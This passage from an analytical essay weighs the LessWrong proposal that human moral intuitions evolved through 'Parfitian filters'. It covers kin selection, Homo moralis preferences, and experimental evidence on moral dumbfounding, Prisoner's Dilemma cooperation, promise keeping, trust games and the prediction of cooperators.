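However, any particular flower still saves a seed by cheating the bee, whatever its siblings do. Selection compares the average result for flowers that carry one gene with the average for flowers that carry another. It can therefore favour flowers that act as if they determined their siblings' behaviour, even though no flower has that power.

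Relatedness isn't always enough for selection to favour helping. Biologists showed in 1992 that if relatives compete with each other as locally as they help each other, the extra offspring of one relative can displace those of another, and the advantage of helping disappears. Perplexed's example avoids this because the red flowers compete with white ones.

The example also differs from the hitchhiker's situation in a way Perplexed didn't discuss. A fare only transfers money, so the driver gains what the traveller loses. With b equal to c, Hamilton's rule fails for any r below 1, so kin selection wouldn't favour paying even your brother for a lift he has already given you, unless the money were worth more to him than to you or affected whether he stopped for others. The nectar is worth giving because it keeps the bee in the field. Without such an effect, selection can favour paying only if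 the driver can tell payers from non-payers in advance. Like relatedness, the driver's judgement then directs benefits more often to those who pay.

### *Homo moralis*

Hamilton's rule concerns acts. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences would evolve if individuals met in pairs, couldn't see each other's preferences, and reproduced according to how well they did. Their answer was an agent that maximises

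u(x, y) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x)

where x is the agent's own strategy, y is its partner's, and π is the material payoff. The first term is what the agent actually gets. The second is what it would get if its partner did the same as it does, which resembles Kant's test of asking what would happen if everyone acted that way. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of morality. At 0 the agent is purely selfish.

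Alger and Weibull found that such preferences are evolutionarily stable when κ equals the degree of assortment, meaning that a small number of individuals with different preferences can't invade. Preferences that lead to different behaviour are generally not stable. Selfishness is therefore the special case in which people meet entirely at random, not a default that evolution has to overcome.

In the helping game above, an agent of this kind helps when κb > c, which is Hamilton's rule again. An altruist who gave weight κ to its partner's payoff would help in exactly the same cases. But the two can choose differently in other games. Suppose two people get 2 each if they both go to a good café, 1 each if they both go to a bad one, and nothing if they go to different cafés. If I expect my partner to go to the bad café, I should go there whether I am selfish or altruistic, since otherwise we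 both get nothing. If I am instead an agent of the first kind with κ = 0.6, the good café scores 1.2 (0.6 × 2) and the bad one only 1, so I would go to the good café and probably miss my partner.

This result is closer to SilasBarta's idea than Frank's is. The stable agent acts partly as though others will choose what it chooses, and it needn't care about them. But the result doesn't depend on agents reading each other's character, so it doesn't model the driver in the hitchhiker problem.

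Alger, Weibull and the biologist Laurent Lehmann (2020) later studied small groups linked by migration, where neighbours may compete for the same places, in *Evolution of Preferences in Structured Populations*. The preferences that evolve there can combine self-interest and the Kantian term with a direct concern for how one's neighbours do. That concern can be spiteful if local competition is strong enough.

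### A new decision theory or new wants?

One commenter suggested that evolution began with creatures that had selfish utility functions and a simple causal decision theory. Because evolution is short-sighted, it made "a quick hack to the utility function" rather than improving the decision theory, and so we came to care about other creatures, especially nice ones.

The commenter who brought up *The Selfish Gene* thought that morals are the part of our utility function that benefits our genes more than it benefits us, so standard decision theory is enough if we count utility in gene copies. This explains parental care well, because caring causes more copies to survive. But it doesn't remove the hitchhiker's problem, because once he is safely in town, his genes also do better if he keeps the money. To explain why he pays, we still need the driver's ability to recognise payers.

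All the models in this section can work through a change in what people want, without people using a new decision theory. Frank and Perplexed describe their accounts that way, and Alger and Weibull's formula is a utility function. A stronger feeling of guilt also seems easier to evolve than a general grasp of acausal links. A more sympathetic commenter thought that evolution had probably done both, but observed that people find acausal reasoning strange and accept it only after long reflection. That would be surprising if we had been using it all along, though SilasBarta could answer that we feel its results without following its steps. The models also assume that morality is an adaptation. Another commenter pointed out that parts of it might be by-products of other traits and might even reduce fitness.

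But the formula is also consistent with SilasBarta's view, stated in the thread, that agents who follow timeless decision theory keep the same terminal values and change the probabilities they attach to outcomes. We can read κ as a selfish agent's probability that its partner's choice will match its own, and the calculations give the same answer.

The two readings of κ make different predictions when the agent learns something about its partner. If κ is a probability, it should change with the evidence, so a selfish agent who reasoned this way would cooperate with its exact copy and cheat a stranger it knew made decisions quite differently. If κ is a fixed weight in what the agent wants, the agent would treat both alike.

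## Evidence from experiments and everyday cases

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether moral intuitions came from Parfitian filters. A direct test would need people who have already received a benefit, promised nothing in return and can gain nothing by paying. It would have to show that they pay because the benefit depended on their willingness to pay. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of this hypothesis, mostly while studying something else.

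### Judgements without reasons

SilasBarta's own evidence comes from Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), *Moral dumbfounding*. They gave students stories about acts that break a taboo but hurt nobody. In the best-known story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer argued with any student who condemned them, pointing out that no harm had come of it. At first 20% of the students said the siblings' behaviour was OK, and by the end 32% did. The other 68% still disapproved, and many people said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". The psychologists used the term "moral dumbfounding" for holding on to a moral judgement without being able to support it.

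SilasBarta found the result in *The Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Truth About Morality* (2002), the dissertation of the philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene. Greene argues that there are no moral truths, that psychology and evolution explain why there seem to be some, and that we would be wise to change how we think and talk about morality. On SilasBarta's reading, Greene thought the students were relying on poor intuitions and choosing irrationally.

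In *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, SilasBarta argued instead that if an act benefits someone only through an acausal link, a person who has to justify it will look for a future benefit and find none, even if the act was the best one available. The tendency to act on such links would also be much older than our ability to examine our own choices, so we shouldn't expect people to explain it. He didn't claim that everyone who falls back on moral principles is choosing well.

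This is a fair reply to Greene, but it doesn't favour the Parfitian filter over other explanations. People who picked up a taboo from their parents would also run out of reasons. To support SilasBarta, the judgements would have to concern acts with acausal links, and sibling incest isn't an obvious example. Nobody has done Julie and Mark a favour that they are failing to repay, and nobody's treatment of them depended on predicting what they would do. Inbreeding harms children, so natural selection could have favoured an aversion to it, and the aversion could persist even when contraception removes the danger. SilasBarta might class the aversion as a kind of parental care, since the children suffer the harm. But then every trait that helps one's offspring would count, and the filter would no longer explain what is special about morality.

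The students may also have had reasons for their judgments. Royzman, Kim and Leeman argued in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (2015) that most people don't believe the story. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate the believability of parts of it from 0 to 100. These undergraduates mostly accepted that the siblings would keep their secret, but tended not to believe that the act was harmless. In the original interviews, some students had said that the relationship would suffer, and the interviewer had overruled them. Royzman and colleagues think that a polite student would then stop mentioning harm without having changed his mind. In their second experiment, they got people to show all the signs of dumbfounding, but the same people later took back those responses.

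Other subjects condemned the act because it broke a rule, so assurances that it was harmless did not address their objection. Royzman and colleagues excluded everyone who doubted the story or appealed to a rule. Of the 14 people left, three still disapproved. The researchers estimated the true rate of dumbfounding at about zero.

If they are right, many of the students had in mind the kind of future harm that SilasBarta thought was missing. The appeals to rules fit his view better. As Royzman and colleagues note, someone may be committed to telling the truth because it generally works out for the best, even if he can't see how it does this time. This is close to SilasBarta's idea that a way of deciding can benefit the person who uses it even when the particular act doesn't, except that here the benefit goes to everyone.

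Cillian McHugh's doctoral thesis, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), points out that the direct evidence for this influential effect came from a single study. McHugh and his colleagues tried to reproduce the effect in 2017. In their interviews, people admitted to having no reasons in 17% of cases. When a computer offered that admission as a possible answer, 20% of a student sample and 16% of an online sample chose it. So dumbfounding probably occurs, but much less often than the 68% figure suggests.

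A result from Uhlmann and Zhu may be more relevant to the hitchhiker. Their participants were more often dumbfounded about a harmless but offensive act than about a harmful one. But they had less trouble justifying a judgement of the person who did it, partly because such behaviour reveals a lot about someone's character. The driver in the desert also has to judge a person, and even a harmless act can help him do so.

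### Cooperating after the other player has cooperated

In *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992), Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had Princeton students play a series of one-shot games on a computer, each against a different opponent. Some of the games were Prisoner's Dilemmas, and sometimes the student learned the opponent's move before choosing. In these dilemmas, the students cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know the opponent's move.

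The 16% cooperation rate matters most for SilasBarta's argument. A player who knows that the opponent has cooperated is in much the same position as the hitchhiker in town, because he already has the benefit and cooperating would only cost him money. If natural selection had made us pay at this point, we might expect cooperation to be highest here, but it was less than half as common as when players didn't know the opponent's choice.

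The 37% fits better with Drescher's view that people feel the pull of acausal links. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people who don't know the other player's move act as if their own choice could influence it, although they don't really believe this, and called it "quasi-magical thinking". They also gave students a version of Newcomb's problem, with a computer program as the predictor, and 65% took only one box. Many people seem to have some feeling for acausal links, but it weakens once they know what the other player has done. An updateless agent wouldn't change its policy on learning this, and a hitchhiker who would change his on reaching town would be left in the desert.

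The experiment differs from the desert case because the opponent's cooperation didn't depend on foreseeing the student's, whereas the driver stops only for someone he expects to pay. A student who understood this could defect in the experiment and still pay the driver. The 16% is therefore weak evidence against SilasBarta, and the figure also varies between experiments. Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues (2006) found the same 16% when people knew the opponent had cooperated, and 34% when they didn't know his move. The corresponding figures were 34% and 40% in Shu Li and John Taplin (2002), and about 68% and 70% in Rachel Croson (1999). Knowing that the opponent had cooperated never made cooperation more common, but in Croson's experiment it made it only slightly less common, and most people returned a favour they had already received.

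### Repaying without a promise

On Perplexed's account, the hitchhiker pays because he gave his word. On SilasBarta's, people should also repay benefits when they have promised nothing.

Christoph Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) found good evidence for the motive Perplexed had in mind. Pairs of people exchanged messages, and then one of them chose between keeping €14 and taking €10 while giving the other a good chance of €12. Many had promised to be generous. Before the choice, Vanberg gave half of the choosers a new partner. Only the choosers knew about the switch, and they could read what their new partner had been told. Choosers were generous about 73% of the time to partners they had made a promise to, and about 54% of the time to new partners who had received a promise from somebody else. People therefore seem to care about keeping their own word. A wish not to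 disappoint their partners can't explain the difference, because both kinds of partner expected generosity to about the same degree.

Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer (2017) later found that expectations do matter when the person choosing helped create them by making a promise. This adds to Perplexed's account without contradicting it. The 54% who were generous to a partner they had promised nothing were being kind, not repaying a benefit, since the partner had done nothing for them. Their generosity therefore doesn't support SilasBarta's view.

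Trust games come closer to Parfit's hitchhiker. One player receives some money, often $10, and can send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the stranger then decides how much to send back. In the standard game the two never speak, so neither promises anything. *Trust Games*, by Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin (2011), combined the results of 162 versions of the game. On average, the first player sent half of the money and the second returned 37% of what was available to return. At that rate, a player who sends $5 gets back about $5.55 of the stranger's $15, a gain of about $0.55.

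Some of that money may be generosity, because people also give money to strangers who have done nothing for them. James Cox (2004) separated generosity from reciprocity in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* by comparing second players in a trust game with people who had the same amounts to divide but hadn't received any of it through another player's trust. The trusted players gave back more than twice as much as the others gave. This is close to a laboratory version of the comparison between Omega and Nomega, the predictor who never rescued anyone. People pay a benefactor more than a bystander, even when they haven't promised to.

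Here SilasBarta's account does better than Perplexed's, at least if honour means only a dislike of breaking one's word. But Perplexed could easily add gratitude to his list of feelings, and Cox's result would fit that too. We can't tell from it whether the second player values repaying people for its own sake or is acting on a link between his own disposition and the trust he received.

### How well strangers can predict us

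If payers did well because drivers could recognise them, people should have some ability to tell who will cooperate. Robert Frank tested this with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*. Strangers talked in groups of three for half an hour, and could discuss the game and make promises. Each then played a Prisoner's Dilemma in private with each of the other two, and predicted their choices. Of the players expected to cooperate, 81% did so. Of those expected to defect, 57% did so, although only about 26% of all players defected.

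These predictions were better than chance but much less accurate than Omega's. About 76% were right, while always predicting cooperation would have been right 74% of the time. The figures imply that players expected cooperation from about 89% of the cooperators and 58% of the defectors. If drivers gave lifts to payers and non-payers at those rates, paying would be the better trait as long as the fare was worth less than about a third of the rescue.

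*We Can See Inside* (Jason Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay, 2016) repeated the main parts of this experiment and also found that people predict better than chance after a short conversation when they know the game is coming. Observers did less well in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven, 2012), which used a television game show where contestants played a Prisoner's Dilemma for large sums. On average, the observers thought cooperators only 7 percentage points more likely to cooperate than defectors. If drivers judged hitchhikers no better than this, payers would do better than non-payers only if the fare were very low.

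Our ancestors may have been better at judging each other, because they mostly dealt with people they had known for years. But the better a driver knows you, the more likely you are to meet him again, and then reputation alone could keep you honest. For a Parfitian filter to matter, there must have been people who could judge each other well and yet had no future dealings to protect. The experiments show that strangers can judge each other a little, but not how often this ability mattered.

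### Copyright and the reversed analogy

SilasBarta had first used the hitchhiker in a political argument. His blog post "Ungrateful Hitchhikers" compared the driver to people deciding whether to produce difficult creative work, who will do so only if the rest of us respect their exclusive rights to it. He thought that refusing to pay for a work because it already exists and anyone can copy it at no cost to the author was like refusing to pay the driver because you are already home.

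A commenter on the LessWrong post reversed the analogy. In this version, the driver represents people who share their work freely on condition that anything built on it also stays free, and the ungrateful hitchhiker is someone who uses that work and copyrights the result. The commenter had reached "full rejection of IP" through an argument of the same form, and concluded that one can rationalise anything this way.

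SilasBarta replied that the two cases differ in important ways. Under copyright law, authors can still release work on condition that others keep it free, but nobody can sell exclusive access without such a law. Giving away work that is good enough to sell is also a real sacrifice, whereas not using something that wouldn't exist without its author is a small one. Finally, authors who want to make a profit don't undermine themselves in the reversed case, because they couldn't have used the free work anyway. The commenter thought one could find such differences indefinitely.

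The commenter seems right to complain that people can use the analogy too easily, though SilasBarta's differences aren't arbitrary. The hitchhiker story stipulates that the rescue depends on the traveller's willingness to pay. For copyright, we would need to find out how much work authors would produce without it, and the story provides no evidence about that. Another commenter noted that the LessWrong post was about where moral intuitions come from, and that such a theory ought to fit the intuitions we already have. This defends the post against the charge of rationalising a political view, but it also means that the theory needs evidence beyond its fit with those intuitions.

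### Exams, shoplifting and punishment

SilasBarta extended the idea to everyday situations in *Real-world Newcomb-like Problems* (2011). In all of them, he argued, you enjoy a larger benefit only because you would accept a smaller harm. Students can use exams to show what they know only because they would pass up the chance to cheat. Shops have low prices and light security only because customers would pass up the chance to steal. His other examples include voting, telling the truth, and not hazing younger students when older ones have hazed you.

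But many people cheat in exams, get away with it and go on taking exams. The hitchhiker can't do the equivalent if the driver predicts perfectly. SilasBarta agreed that a cheat doesn't find himself in a world without tests. He meant that cheating comes in degrees. However closely a school watches its students, they could cheat in some more elaborate way, and mostly they don't. The less cheating an examiner expects, the more informative a good mark is, so students who hold back already live in a world where marks are worth more.

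This is true of students as a group, but a single cheat in an honest class gets nearly the full benefit of everyone else's honesty. Suppose a certificate is worth 100 to each of 100 students if nobody cheats, and loses 1 for every student who does. Cheating raises the cheat's own result by 20. A student whose choice is independent of the others gains 19 by cheating. He does better by staying honest only if his choice is linked to those of at least 20 others, so that if he cheats, they do too and his certificate loses at least 21. Whether students' decisions are linked that closely is a factual question. One commenter made the related point that we learn far more about our society from seeing how many people vote than from our own decision about voting.

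Another commenter thought that fear of being caught explained most of the honesty, and offered fishing as a counterexample, because fishermen often overfish even though the fish often disappear as a result. SilasBarta answered that both effects exist, and that any explanation of why students don't cheat more must rely partly on their acting as if they took acausal consequences into account. But a student who simply thinks cheating is wrong, or who overestimates the risk of being caught, would behave the same way. SilasBarta allows for the second possibility in the entry on shoplifting, writing that customers may hold back because of "incorrect beliefs about the success probability".

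The longest disagreement was about punishment. SilasBarta argued that a society which considered only future consequences would be at the mercy of criminals who pointed out that punishing them is expensive and can't change the past. The commenter replied that a judge could answer such a criminal without acausal reasoning, because hanging him will deter others. SilasBarta objected that deterrence doesn't explain why a punishment that nobody has ever used can still deter, or why punishing past criminals stops deterring if the state promises to spare future ones. But we should expect both facts if people are deterred by what they think will happen to them. A punishment would resemble the hitchhiker's payment only if nobody else would ever hear about it and the criminal would never offend again. Many people would still want to punish him, and SilasBarta's theory could help to explain this wish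 more than it could help to explain the practice of public punishment.
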